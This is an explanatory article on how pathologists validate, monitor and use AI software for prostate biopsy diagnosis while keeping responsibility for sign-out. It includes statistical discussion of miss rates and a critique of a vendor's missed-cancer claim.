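# How pathologists use AI findings in diagnostic reports and keep responsibility for the diagnosis

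## How a pathology report is made and what AI adds to it

Pathologists are doctors who identify disease by examining tissue, cells and body fluids. When a surgeon removes a lump or a urologist takes a needle biopsy, a pathologist studies the tissue under magnification and writes a report naming the disease. If it is cancer, the pathologist also reports how aggressive it looks and how much of it there is. Surgeons and oncologists rely on the report when they choose a treatment. Over the past twenty years, laboratories have begun to scan their glass slides into high-resolution digital pictures called whole-slide images. Companies have trained artificial intelligence (AI) software on these images to find cancer, grade it, measure it and predict its course. A pathologist still finalises and authorises the report, a step called sign-out, and by doing so takes responsibility for the diagnosis.

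### From biopsy to sign-out

The prostate biopsy is a good example to follow from start to finish. Prostate cancer is the most commonly diagnosed cancer in England, and *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology*, a review from August 2026, lists prostate and breast pathology among the areas with the strongest evidence for AI.

A man with a raised blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes, normally has an MRI scan first. If the scan looks suspicious, a urologist usually passes a needle through the skin between the scrotum and the anus and takes thin cylinders of tissue, called cores, from six to eight sites, with up to four cores from any spot that stood out on the scan. *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), an appraisal plan from NICE, which advises the National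 Health Service (NHS) on new technologies, describes the next steps. The cores go straight into formalin, which preserves the structure of the cells. Laboratory staff set them in paraffin wax, cut very thin slices, mount the slices on glass and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that colour cell nuclei blue and most other material pink. Prostate cores need careful handling because they tend to curl and break. In a digital laboratory, a scanner then captures each slide as a whole-slide image.

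The pathologist examines how the glands are arranged and how the individual cells look. If there is cancer, the report must cover a fixed list of items, including the type of cancer, the number of cores that contain it, its longest length, its grade and whether it has grown around nerves. If the routine stain leaves doubt, the pathologist can order immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to show particular proteins. Benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells, which cancerous glands lack. Antibodies to the proteins p63 and high-molecular-weight keratin stain that layer, while an antibody to the enzyme AMACR tends to stain cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy*, Alwahaibi (2026) lists benign conditions that mimic cancer, including atrophy and basal cell hyperplasia, and warns that these stains may be inconclusive when the sample is small or fragmented.

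A difficult case may also go to a colleague or a specialist centre for a second opinion, which adds days. The Royal College of Pathologists expects laboratories to authorise 80% of reports within seven calendar days of the biopsy and 90% within ten. After sign-out, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet as a multidisciplinary team to consider the report alongside the scan, the PSA level and the patient's general health and wishes. The options for a cancer confined to the prostate include regular monitoring (active surveillance), surgery and radiotherapy.

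### Why the diagnosis is a judgment

Pathologists need clinical information as well as the slide to make a diagnosis. *Dataset for histopathology reports for prostatic carcinoma* (Oxley, Colling and colleagues, 2024), the Royal College's reporting standard, lists what the urologist has to supply on the request form, including details that can change how the tissue is interpreted. Hormone treatment alters the look of both benign and malignant glands, so a grade given afterwards may not mean what it usually means. Tumour can persist for at least two years after external radiotherapy even when the treatment is working. A tiny, low-grade cancer matters much more in a first biopsy than in a biopsy from a man already under surveillance for one. The urologist also has to state how many cores were taken, because cores break up on the way to the laboratory and a pathologist who counted the pieces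 could report too many positive cores.

Experts disagree more visibly about the grade than about any other part of the report. The American pathologist Donald Gleason devised the Gleason system in 1966 to grade prostate cancer by its growth pattern. Pathologists now use three patterns. In pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4 they are fused, poorly formed or sieve-like (cribriform), and in pattern 5 the cancer has largely stopped forming glands. A biopsy's Gleason score is the sum of the most common pattern and the highest other pattern present, so a cancer that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3+4=7. A cancer with only pattern 3 scores 3+3=6, the lowest score in current use. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* summarises how specialists revised the rules at consensus conferences in 2005, 2014 and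 2019. In 2014 they introduced five Grade Groups. Grade Group 1 is a score of 6 or less, Group 2 is 3+4, Group 3 is 4+3, Group 4 is a score of 8, and Group 5 is 9 or 10.

A single step on this scale can change treatment. Oxley and colleagues reproduce the Cambridge Prognostic Groups, a five-level risk table that combines PSA, Grade Group and tumour stage. A man with a PSA of 8 and a tumour confined to the prostate falls into risk group 1 if the pathologist assigns Grade Group 1, risk group 2 for Grade Group 2, and risk group 4 for Grade Group 4.

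But the patterns blend into one another. *The evolution of prostate cancer grading* singles out the line between patterns 3 and 4 as crucial for treatment and hard to draw, especially where glands are poorly formed. *Prostate cancer grading* (2026) adds that a slice that grazes the edge of a normal-looking gland can make it look malformed. Very small areas of cancer also give pathologists little tissue to judge. And because a biopsy samples only a small part of the prostate, two pathologists could agree on the slide and still both underestimate the disease.

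Researchers usually measure such disagreement with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, kappa for Gleason patterns ranged from 0.23 in one group of pathologists to 1.00 in another, and most discrepancies were between patterns 3 and 4 or between 4 and 5. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* reports that most published results on Gleason grading show fair to moderate agreement. Agreement on other items in the report is little better. Four experienced urological pathologists disagreed in 24.5% of biopsies about whether cancer had grown around nerves, according to *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*. *Unexpectedly high variability in determining tumour extent in prostatic biopsies* describes disagreement even about the length of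 tumours in ten standard cases.

### What the software returns

A whole-slide image is too large for most AI models to process at once, so the software typically cuts it into thousands of small tiles, scores each tile and combines the scores into a result for the slide. This result, the AI output, can take several forms, some of which a pathologist can check more fully than others.

Marked areas are the easiest to check, because the pathologist can zoom in on the same glands and agree or disagree. Paige Prostate, now a product of the US company Tempus, marks the area of a slide most likely to contain cancer. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, authorised it in 2021 only as an adjunct to the pathologist's full examination. Several competing products also colour the glands by Gleason pattern. A pathologist can dispute those colours gland by gland, although at the border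 between patterns 3 and 4 a second look may not settle whether the pathologist or the software is right. A missing mark means only that the software scored the tissue as unsuspicious, and the pathologist has to examine that tissue in full to check it.

Pathologists can check counts and measurements less precisely. DeepDx Prostate, from the Korean company Deep Bio, calculates the proportion of the tumour in each Gleason pattern and recalculates it when the user edits the marked areas. The Royal College now requires biopsy reports to include the percentage of pattern 4. An experienced pathologist can see that a figure of 10% should have been 40%, but could hardly tell whether 10% or 15% is right without outlining every gland by hand. The same applies to cell counts. Software from the Swedish company CellaVision has sorted and counted white cells in blood smears since 2001, and users can look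 through the cells it has put in each class.

Pathologists cannot check AI predictions of outcome or gene changes by looking at the slide. ArteraAI Prostate predicts outcome from the biopsy image and clinical data. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's survey of FDA records, identifies it as the first prognostic tool for whole-slide images that the FDA has authorised. In July 2026 the Puerto Rican laboratory CorePlus announced that it had begun using the ArteraAI Prostate Test routinely, according to Imaging Technology News' *CorePlus Integrates Prostate Cancer Risk Stratification Tool into Digital Pathology Diagnostic Workflow* (2026). Research models also infer mutations from the routine stain. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* gives the example of microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair, in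 cancers of the womb. A pathologist can confirm that the software read the right slide and that the slide was of good quality, but testing the prediction itself requires running the molecular test or waiting years for the outcome.

Triage scores determine which cases a pathologist reads first, or how closely the pathologist reads them. AIRAProstate, from AIRA Matrix, first sorts tissue into benign and suspicious, and a laboratory could use those labels to order its worklist. NICE lists triage among the ways laboratories use such products. The pathologist discovers a wrong "suspicious" label on opening the case, but a wrong "benign" label is harder to catch if it has led the pathologist to look less carefully.

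The most recent addition is draft text. AIRAProstate, for example, also creates a report automatically from its findings. A pathologist can read and correct every line, but how well a line can be checked depends on the output it is based on. A sentence about tumour length is easier to check than one about grade, because length is a measurement and grade is a disputed category.

Most products combine several of these outputs. Ibex Prostate, for instance, highlights suspicious areas, grades them, measures tumour length and can order immunohistochemistry before the pathologist opens the case. The reliability of one function is therefore weak evidence that another is reliable, even within the same product.

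### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Researchers score a tool against a reference standard, the diagnosis that the study treats as correct. The table uses invented counts for a cancer-detection tool that has analyzed 1,000 slides.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 285 | 70 | 355 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 630 | 645 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

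Sensitivity is the share of cancer slides that the tool flags, here 285 of 300, or 95%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free slides that it does not flag, 630 of 700, or 90%. A pathologist looking at a flagged slide wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged slides that contain cancer, 285 of 355, or 80%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged slides that are free of cancer, 630 of 645, or 97.7%.

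Predictive values depend on how common cancer is among the slides. Suppose a laboratory uses the same tool on 1,000 slides, of which only 100 contain cancer. The tool flags 95 of those, along with 90 of the 900 clean slides. The positive predictive value drops to 51% and the negative predictive value rises to 99.4%, although the tool still misses one cancer slide in twenty. A high negative predictive value can therefore result from a low proportion of cancer slides as much as from a good tool. In the study that the FDA reviewed for Paige Prostate, 171 of 527 slide images (about a third) contained cancer, so its predictive values would not apply to a laboratory with a smaller proportion of positive slides.

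A tool's measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts slides or patients. A man has several slides, and a tool that misses cancer on one may flag it on another. But each slide also adds a chance of a false alarm. With a specificity of 90% per slide, a healthy man with ten slides has a 65% chance of at least one false flag, if errors on different slides are independent. Brazzelli and Boyers (2026) plan separate analyses by patient, by reader and by slide in *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis*, the protocol for NICE's evidence review.

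The reference standard for grading is a set of opinions, usually the consensus of a panel of pathologists. When a tool's grade on a borderline case is counted as an error, it may still match the grade given by the pathologists who were outvoted.

### How far laboratories use these tools in 2026

The FDA has so far authorised few AI tools for tissue slides. Innolitics counts 51 pathology-related AI devices authorised by April 2026, but most analyse blood or DNA. Only seven analyse whole-slide images, and four of those are stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. The other three are Paige Prostate, ArteraAI Prostate and Ibex's Galen Second Read, all for the prostate.

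Many laboratories also lack the images that the software needs. In the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026), 26% of 378 US practice leaders said their practice digitises slides, and 15% of practices use the images for primary diagnosis. The College's *Download CAP's Latest Pathology Workforce and Economic Trends* put the share that digitises at 28% in 2024, up from 20% in 2022. The share does not seem to have grown since then, though the two surveys may not have reached the same practices.

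Britain has gone further with scanning. NICE reports that about 80% of acute and specialist hospital trusts use digital images for primary diagnosis, though only about 51 trusts report more than half of their cases that way. The extent of AI use is less clear. NICE lists five of eight prostate AI products as in NHS use but doesn't say how many laboratories use them or for how many cases. In March 2026 the Royal College of Pathologists (2026) was still asking its members how they used AI. In July, Oxford University Hospitals' *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) still described its project as one of the first real-time uses of AI in NHS tissue diagnosis.

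Health Technology Wales' *Guidance published on AI assisted tools for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2024) found too little evidence to support routine adoption of these tools. NICE has scheduled a committee meeting for 18 November 2026 and expects to publish its guidance in April 2027.

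## Testing a tool on local cases and monitoring it afterwards

A regulator's authorisation shows that a tool worked on the slides in the manufacturer's studies, but a laboratory still has to test the tool on its own slides before using it for patients. In the United States, both CLIA, the federal rules for clinical laboratories, and the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, require validation of any new test or diagnostic aid, whether or not the FDA has approved it. The College's 2019 teaching case, *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology*, explains these requirements. The laboratory's medical director decides how many cases to test and sets the pass mark.

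### Why accuracy varies between laboratories

Scanners are a well-documented cause of variation in AI results. They differ in optics, colour calibration and image compression, so the same slide can look different on each scanner and software can score it differently. For *SCORPION* (2025), researchers at the company Lunit scanned each of 480 tissue samples on five scanners, so that any difference in a model's results for one sample must come from the scanner. Developers train foundation models on large collections of slides and then adapt them to particular tasks. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that these models' results for the same tissue still varied with the scanner.

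The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, can miss this effect because it measures only how well a tool ranks diseased slides above healthy ones. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which scanning the same slides on a different scanner hardly changed the models' AUC but altered their calibration. A tool is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the slides that score 0.8 contain cancer. Suppose a tool flags every slide that scores above 0.5, and a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the tool no longer flags cancers that used to score between 0.5 and 0.6.

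One cancer-detection tool's accuracy varied by 5% to 15% depending on the scanner, according to the Digital Pathology Association's guidance, *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026). The same guidance includes the example of Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised only for images from one Philips scanner. Many hospitals nevertheless use AI tools without confirming that anyone has validated them for the hospital's scanners, according to *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026), an interview with Silberman that gives no figures.

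*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes how tools lose accuracy when a laboratory's stains or scanners differ from those used for the training images. Further training made ten foundation models less sensitive to these differences. This helps developers, but a laboratory still has to find out whether the product it bought is affected.

A tool's performance also depends on the mix of patients and cases. A prostate tool that did well on large, obvious cancers might do worse in a hospital that mostly biopsies men under surveillance for tiny ones. An accurate tool can also be of little use. Albert (2025), in the College's magazine, describes a model at Emory University that alerts doctors to bleeding in the brain. Doctors largely ignored its alerts about inpatients, many of whom had just had surgery and were expected to have blood there.

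### From the intended use to the first patient

Geneva University Hospitals has published an unusually detailed record of how it tested software it built to find *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, on slides stained by immunohistochemistry (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*). A laboratory that buys an authorised product can skip the development work but runs much the same tests.

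Testing begins with defining what the tool will be used for. The Geneva team wanted a screening aid that would miss almost no infections and would save pathologists time. They listed what could go wrong, how often it could happen, how serious it would be, and how easily someone would notice. One risk came from the control tissue that laboratories mount beside a patient's sample to check that the stain has worked. This tissue contains the bacteria, and the software could mistake it for the patient's, which made 5% to 10% of slides falsely positive. Users also need to know a tool's limits. In the College's teaching case, a tool for cervical biopsies labels herpes-infected cells "benign reactive". The label is correct within the tool's categories, which don't include infections, but a pathologist who relied on the tool to find infections would miss the herpes.

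The laboratory next chooses the test cases. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises that test slides should reflect routine use as closely as possible. The Geneva team ran an early version on 132 routine slides from a two-week period. Consecutive slides like these show how a tool performs in routine work, but they include few rare cancers or benign mimics, so a laboratory may add difficult cases from its archive. It then has to report results for the two groups separately, because accuracy on hand-picked cases is a poor guide to accuracy in routine work.

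The laboratory also has to choose the reference standard against which it will score the tool. Silberman and colleagues recommend using at least three pathologists as a general rule, because a single reader's habits could otherwise be treated as correct. They accept one pathologist for a local check, since many laboratories cannot spare more. If the tool predicts a gene change, the standard has to be a test such as a molecular test. If the original pathologist overlooked a small cancer in an archive case and the reviewer overlooks it again, the slide counts as benign, and the laboratory will count the tool's correct flag as an error.

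Laboratories should test the scanner before testing the algorithm on its images. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (2021), a guideline from the American Society for Clinical Pathology and the College of American Pathologists, calls for 60 cases, plus 20 more if the laboratory will also scan special stains. Each pathologist reads the same cases on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart to limit the effect of memory. If the two sets of diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should look for the cause before it tests the algorithm. As Silberman told Allerton, separate tests let a laboratory tell whether a problem comes from the images or from the software.

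A laboratory has to set the pass mark before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. In the College's teaching case, an imaginary laboratory requires 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity and tests its tool on 200 cervical biopsies. The tool detects dysplasia, abnormal growth that can turn into cancer, with 95% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and the laboratory adopts it. But the tool passed narrowly, and the sample was small. If 100 of the biopsies contained dysplasia and the tool found 95 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. *Sample Size Analysis for Machine Learning Clinical Validation Studies* argues that the purpose of a validation study is to measure performance precisely, so researchers should work out beforehand how many cases they need.

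Geneva's pass marks covered speed, consistency between scanners and pathologists' confidence as well as accuracy. On every positive slide, at least one of the 20 regions that the tool ranked highest had to contain the bacteria. The tool had to shorten diagnosis by a statistically significant amount, take less than five minutes per slide, and lead to the same diagnosis on both of the hospital's scanner models. Pathologists also had to rate their confidence in its results at 2.7 or more out of 3. The tool scored 2.5 in the first survey, largely because of false positives. The team added software that filters out debris and other artefacts, but the score rose only to 2.6. They then retrained the model on image patches that pathologists had flagged during routine work, and it scored 2.93 in the third survey. In the final tests, the tool missed no positive slides, and average reading time fell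 from 36 to 27 seconds.

The team had decided in advance to leave out slides with known problems, such as blur or unusually large pieces of tissue. It excluded only one slide from the final survey for this reason, so this hardly affected the figures. But the tool's record provides little evidence of how it performs on such slides.

Geneva trained its staff after the quality officer, the laboratory manager and the department's leaders had approved the test results. The pathologists worked through the written procedure, watched demonstrations in the viewer they use every day, learned the tool's known weaknesses and signed a form. The technicians learned how to restart the software and find its logs. A technician, the laboratory manager and the quality officer then completed a final checklist, which released the tool for routine use. It had already run for about a year as a trial version, labelled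 as not validated for clinical use. Building and testing this fairly simple tool took more than three years, partly because it was the team's first and connecting it to the slide viewer was slow.

### The University of Texas Medical Branch

The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston bought its software instead. Its pathologists had worked from digital slides since 2021, and early in 2025 the department introduced Ibex's tools for prostate and breast cancer. According to Albert, the department's chair, Harshwardhan Thaker, tested the prostate tool on 318 slides from the archive, 214 benign and 104 malignant. The set included high-grade and low-grade cancers, cores with only a little cancer, unusual variants and benign mimics. Thaker reviewed every slide to confirm the original diagnosis and, for the cancers, the Gleason score.

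The tool rates each slide's probability of cancer as high, medium or low. It rated 91% of the cancers high and the rest medium. Because none was rated low, Thaker put the sensitivity at 100%. The tool rated two of the 214 benign slides high, which gives a specificity of 99%.

The two percentages use different cut-offs: the sensitivity counts a high or medium rating as a detection, but the specificity counts only high ratings as false alarms. Sensitivity is 91% if only high ratings count as detections. Specificity would be lower than 99% if medium ratings counted as false alarms and the tool rated some benign slides medium, but Albert's article doesn't report how many it rated that way. The difference matters because the department's pathologists look at both medium and high slides when they sort the day's cases.

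The software analyses the slides overnight as the laboratory scans them and ranks them by likelihood of cancer. Pathologists triage the slides in the morning, before the laboratory's late-morning deadline for ordering immunohistochemistry. Missing that deadline can add a day to an urgent case. Vidarshi Muthukumarana, a pathologist who uses the tool daily, first opens only the slides with medium or high ratings and decides which need more stains. She estimates that this has halved her time on triage. She then reads every slide, including those with low ratings. A two-part prostate biopsy still means reading 36 slides, and her time on diagnosis has not fallen.

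The department also does not use the tool's Gleason grading function, which Muthukumarana wants to see validated locally first. Residents, the doctors in specialist training, have no login, because the department wants them to learn to recognise tumours without the software's heat map. Muthukumarana still goes through cases with them and compares their opinions with the software's findings. Fellows, who are further along in their training, get access after six months.

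### What "no misses in 104 cancers" proves

A tool that misses no cancers in a test may still miss some in use. Statisticians handle this by finding the highest miss rate that the result does not rule out. Call the true miss rate *p*. If the cancers are independent of one another, the chance that the tool detects all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

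(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 104 cancers this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/104), or about 2.8%. A tool that misses 2.8% of cancers has a one in twenty chance of missing none of the 104. In a laboratory with 1,000 cancer slides a year, it would miss about 28 of them.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the upper limit is about 3/*n*. For 104 cancers, the upper limit is about 3/104, or 2.9%. By the same rule, a laboratory needs about 300 cancers without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of cancers, and about 3,000 to show that it misses fewer than 0.1%.

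| Cancers tested, none missed | Upper limit, exact | Upper limit, rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| 33 | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 104 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The small samples in the table matter because misses are most likely among difficult cancers. If 15 of the 104 Texas cancers had been tiny, the test could not have ruled out an 18% miss rate for that group. Geneva's final survey included 33 positive slides, so the absence of misses is still compatible with a miss rate of almost 9%.

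Even these limits are optimistic if the test slides differ from future ones. Slides from one patient tend to be alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number from different patients. The mix of cancers matters too. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reports that software from the Singapore company Qritive detected cancer on all 109 malignant slides, which puts the upper limit for its miss rate at 2.7%. But only four of those slides were Grade Group 1, while 38 were Grade Group 5, and all the images came from one scanner model. The tool also assigns Grade Groups, and these matched the reference standard on only 57 of the 109 slides.

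The tool missed none of 104 cancers, which is reasonable evidence for the way Texas uses it. If the software gives a cancer a low rating, the pathologist still reads the slide but may order stains a day late. The same evidence would be far from enough if nobody read the slides with low ratings.

### Recommendations from the professions

Professional guidance on these tests is recent. In *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, a concept paper for the College of American Pathologists, Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) noted that laboratories had no formal guidelines, and they made 15 recommendations. According to the summary in CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2024), laboratories should assess the risks, test on varied real-world data with a suitable reference standard, calculate the sample size, check that results are repeatable,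 train users and assess their competence, control later changes and keep monitoring. The concept paper also distinguishes verification from validation. A laboratory that uses an authorised tool unmodified has to verify it by confirming that it performs as the manufacturer describes. A laboratory that modifies a tool or builds its own has to validate it by establishing its performance from the beginning.

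People in the field do not always make this distinction. Albert reports that even a tool with FDA approval needs a "full validation". Nicholas Spies, a member of the College's AI committee, advises at least as much rigour as for an ordinary laboratory test until better guidelines exist. Both standards require the laboratory to test the tool on its own cases.

The College has since moved towards firmer rules. Its AI committee planned to submit an implementation guide to a journal in 2026, and its chair, Matthew Hanna, told Albert that the published evidence was nearly sufficient for formal guidelines. The College's December 2025 accreditation checklist newly requires laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks in advance, starting when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow (Newitt, 2026, *2025 checklist*). The same edition revised the section on digital pathology, though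 much of that work concerned pathologists who read images away from the laboratory (Newitt, 2026).

The Digital Pathology Association's 2026 statement, by Silberman and colleagues, also makes 15 recommendations but is more specific about the technology. A working group from universities and industry drew up the recommendations without a formal systematic review. Laboratories should have evidence for each tool on every scanner model they use it with, and should record the scanner settings if staff can change them. They should measure both accuracy and reliability (whether results stay the same across repeated runs, stain batches and scanners). Laboratories and manufacturers should state the smallest amount of tissue or tumour that a tool can handle. Laboratories should use each tool only for its intended purpose, and a qualified pathologist should oversee all clinical AI.

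Experts disagree about how much testing a laboratory should repeat when it buys a different scanner. Silberman and colleagues accept a concordance study, in which the laboratory scans the same slides on both machines and compares the tool's results. They argue that full revalidation for every scanner would slow adoption without clearly improving safety. Janowczyk and colleagues treat a new scanner model as a major change that requires comprehensive retesting, and accept a shorter comparison only when the replacement is the same model.

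The shorter route is safe only if the laboratory checks what kinds of disagreement it finds. Silberman and colleagues give 95% agreement as an example of a pass mark and say that riskier uses need a higher one. In a set of 300 slides, 100 of them with cancer, the tool's results could differ between the old and new scanners on 15 slides and still reach 95% agreement. If all 15 were cancers that the tool flagged on the old scanner but not on the new one, its sensitivity would have dropped by 15 percentage points.

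### Daily controls and slow drift

A tool that passes every test can still become less accurate later, a change known as drift. Janowczyk and colleagues point out that an algorithm with fixed software versions gives the same result for the same image, so a decline in accuracy usually comes from a change elsewhere, such as in the stain, the scanner or the handling of data. They advise laboratories to correct that change first and to be very cautious about adjusting the algorithm, because an adjusted algorithm is in effect a new version that needs to be validated again.

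The University of Pittsburgh wrote its own monitoring procedures because it had no formal guidelines to follow. Its AI centre runs a daily control on a tool that measures immunohistochemistry stains, much as laboratories do for blood tests. Every month, staff check whether that tool and others still match their original output. The others include one that detects acid-fast bacilli, the group of bacteria that causes tuberculosis, and one that assists with prostate cancer diagnosis. For these two, the centre also has a standard set of cases with known answers, and it aims to measure their performance at least every six months. Hanna, who works at the centre, told Albert that experts agree on the need for monitoring but have not settled how or how often to do it.

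A laboratory that runs the same stored images through the software each day as a control will notice a faulty update or a broken connection, but not a weaker stain or an ageing scanner lamp, because the stored images never change. To catch those problems, staff have to stain and scan new sections of control tissue.

Sudden failures are fairly easy to spot. Hanna gives the example of a hospital that replaces its records system and starts sending a model data in a format it cannot handle. Nearly every case then goes wrong, and the pathologists notice. Slow drift comes from small changes in reagents, staining or patients, and may affect only some of a tool's results. In the College of American Pathologists' podcast *CIPI Connections*, Hanna warned that this kind of decline may be harder to detect than in an ordinary laboratory test.

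Chance makes slow drift even harder to detect. If a tool's miss rate rises from 2% to 6%, a check of four positive slides has only a 22% chance of including a miss. With 50 positive slides the chance is 95%, but a single miss would be weak evidence of a rise, because a tool with the original 2% rate would also miss at least one of 50 slides 64% of the time. To tell the two rates apart, the laboratory would need to check many more slides or combine its results over many months.

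Geneva therefore combines small manual checks with continuous automatic ones. Every quarter, and after events such as a scanner software update, staff check four slides from each scanner model. Software tracks the quality of incoming images, the spread of the tool's scores and the proportion of slides it calls positive. Because these figures cover every slide and don't require anyone to establish the correct diagnosis, they can reveal a gradual shift early, though not its cause. A rise in positive results could mean that the stain has become darker or that more patients are infected.

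To monitor the tool's performance, a pathologist has to reread a sample of cases without seeing the AI output and compare the results. Counting how often pathologists overrule the tool is a poor substitute, because the count falls when the tool makes fewer mistakes but also when pathologists begin to accept its mistakes.

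## When the pathologist sees the AI output

Pathologists can see the AI output before they open a case, while they examine it, or after they have recorded a diagnosis. The same software can often work at all three points, but the timing affects which mistakes it can prevent or encourage and how much time it takes.

### Triage, concurrent read and second read

In triage, the software analyses slides as soon as the laboratory has scanned them, and the pathologist sees a sorted worklist or a label beside each case. Triage can bring forward a cancer that would have waited in the routine queue because the doctor who took the biopsy did not suspect it. It can also delay a diagnosis if the software gives a cancer a low rating and the case drops down the list, or lead to a missed cancer if the low rating makes the pathologist read the slide less carefully. Triage adds little reading time, but the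 software has to finish before the pathologist starts work, and each case that moves up the list makes others wait longer.

In a concurrent read, the pathologist can see the AI's marks, heat maps or suggested grades as soon as the case opens. These can draw attention to a tiny cancer the pathologist might have missed and help them decide whether a doubtful area needs immunohistochemistry. But the pathologist may stop searching after checking the marked areas, or a suggested grade may bias their own. The laboratory also has no record of what the pathologist would have diagnosed alone, so it cannot tell afterwards whether the software changed the report.

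In a second read, the pathologist examines the whole case and records a diagnosis before seeing the AI output. Both cancer-detection tools that the FDA has authorised for prostate biopsies work this way. With Paige Prostate, the pathologist sees the software's mark only after an initial review of the slide (FDA, 2025). Galen Second Read, which Ibex now calls Ibex Prostate Detect in the United States, analyses only cases that a pathologist has already called benign. It can therefore catch a missed cancer, but not a benign area that the pathologist mistook for cancer. Wrongly flagging benign tissue can lead to an unnecessary stain or, at worst, a false diagnosis of cancer.

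A second read usually takes longer because the pathologist has to go back to slides they have already read. The best estimate of the difference comes from radiology. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that second reads added 78 seconds per case and concurrent reads saved 11 seconds, though neither change was statistically significant. In pathology, *AI for pathologists* reports that software for finding cancer in lymph nodes reduced mean reading time from 54.7 to 42.1 seconds per slide. Pathologists were faster still, at 26.2 seconds, when they had immunohistochemistry instead of AI, but those stains cost money and take time to prepare.

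A small experiment in another specialty raises doubts about whether a second read, in which the pathologist commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI output, better protects independent judgment. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave doctors 82 difficult written cases in endocrinology, the study of hormone disorders. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then saw the AI's suggestions and could revise their answers. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the suggestions from the start. Accuracy was similar, with the first group's main diagnosis right in 48% to 56% of cases and the second group's in 45% to 62%.

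The doctors who saw the AI's suggestions after recording their own diagnosis agreed with it more closely than the junior specialists who saw them from the start. The correlation between the doctors' final answers and the AI's was 0.72 to 0.88 in the first group and 0.29 to 0.60 in the second. This is weak evidence about pathology, because the groups were small and made up of different doctors, and reading a case history is unlike reading a slide. But it suggests that recording a diagnosis first doesn't guarantee an independent final answer.

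### The missed-cancer figure for Ibex Prostate Detect

A second read is attractive mainly because it may find missed cancers, and companies advertise how many their tools find. When the FDA authorised Ibex Prostate Detect in January 2025, Ibex Medical Analytics announced that the tool had "identified a 13% rate of missed cancers" among consecutive patients whose biopsies pathologists had first diagnosed as benign. The company's footnote cited unpublished studies. CAP TODAY (2025) repeated the figure and attributed it to the company. In Urology Times, Clarke (2025) misreported the figure as the share of AI-identified cancer cases that pathologists without AI had missed.

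The 13% figure comes from a test described in the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces in full on its page *Galen™ Second Read™* (2025). The company ran the software on 347 archived cases that pathologists had called benign. The software flagged 202 of them, and expert pathologists confirmed a positive finding on the flagged slides in 46 cases, or 13% of the 347.

This percentage is a share of the patients with a benign diagnosis, so it doesn't directly measure the share of cancers that pathologists miss. Suppose a laboratory diagnoses cancer in 600 men and gives another 400 a benign diagnosis. If 13% of the 400 had an overlooked cancer, pathologists would have missed 52 cancers out of 652, or 8%. The FDA study enrolled only cases with a benign diagnosis, so nobody can calculate the share of missed cancers from it.

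The 46 findings were not all cancers. The FDA also counted atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) as positive, which is a small group of glands that look suspicious but do not prove cancer. The summary doesn't include the number of ASAP findings. The accurate claim is that the tool found an overlooked cancer or ASAP in 13% of men with a benign diagnosis.

The announcement also leaves out the false alarms. The software flagged 58% of the cases, and pathologists would have had to reopen more than three false alarms for each confirmed finding. The FDA estimated the tool's specificity per case at 46.9% and its sensitivity at 80.8%, so the software would still miss about one in five of the patients whose disease the first pathologist had overlooked. Ibex also advertised a 99.6% positive predictive value for its heat maps. That figure is the proportion of tissue in the heat maps' reddest areas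 that was cancer, measured on 27 slides. In the larger study, 14% of the slides the software flagged were positive.

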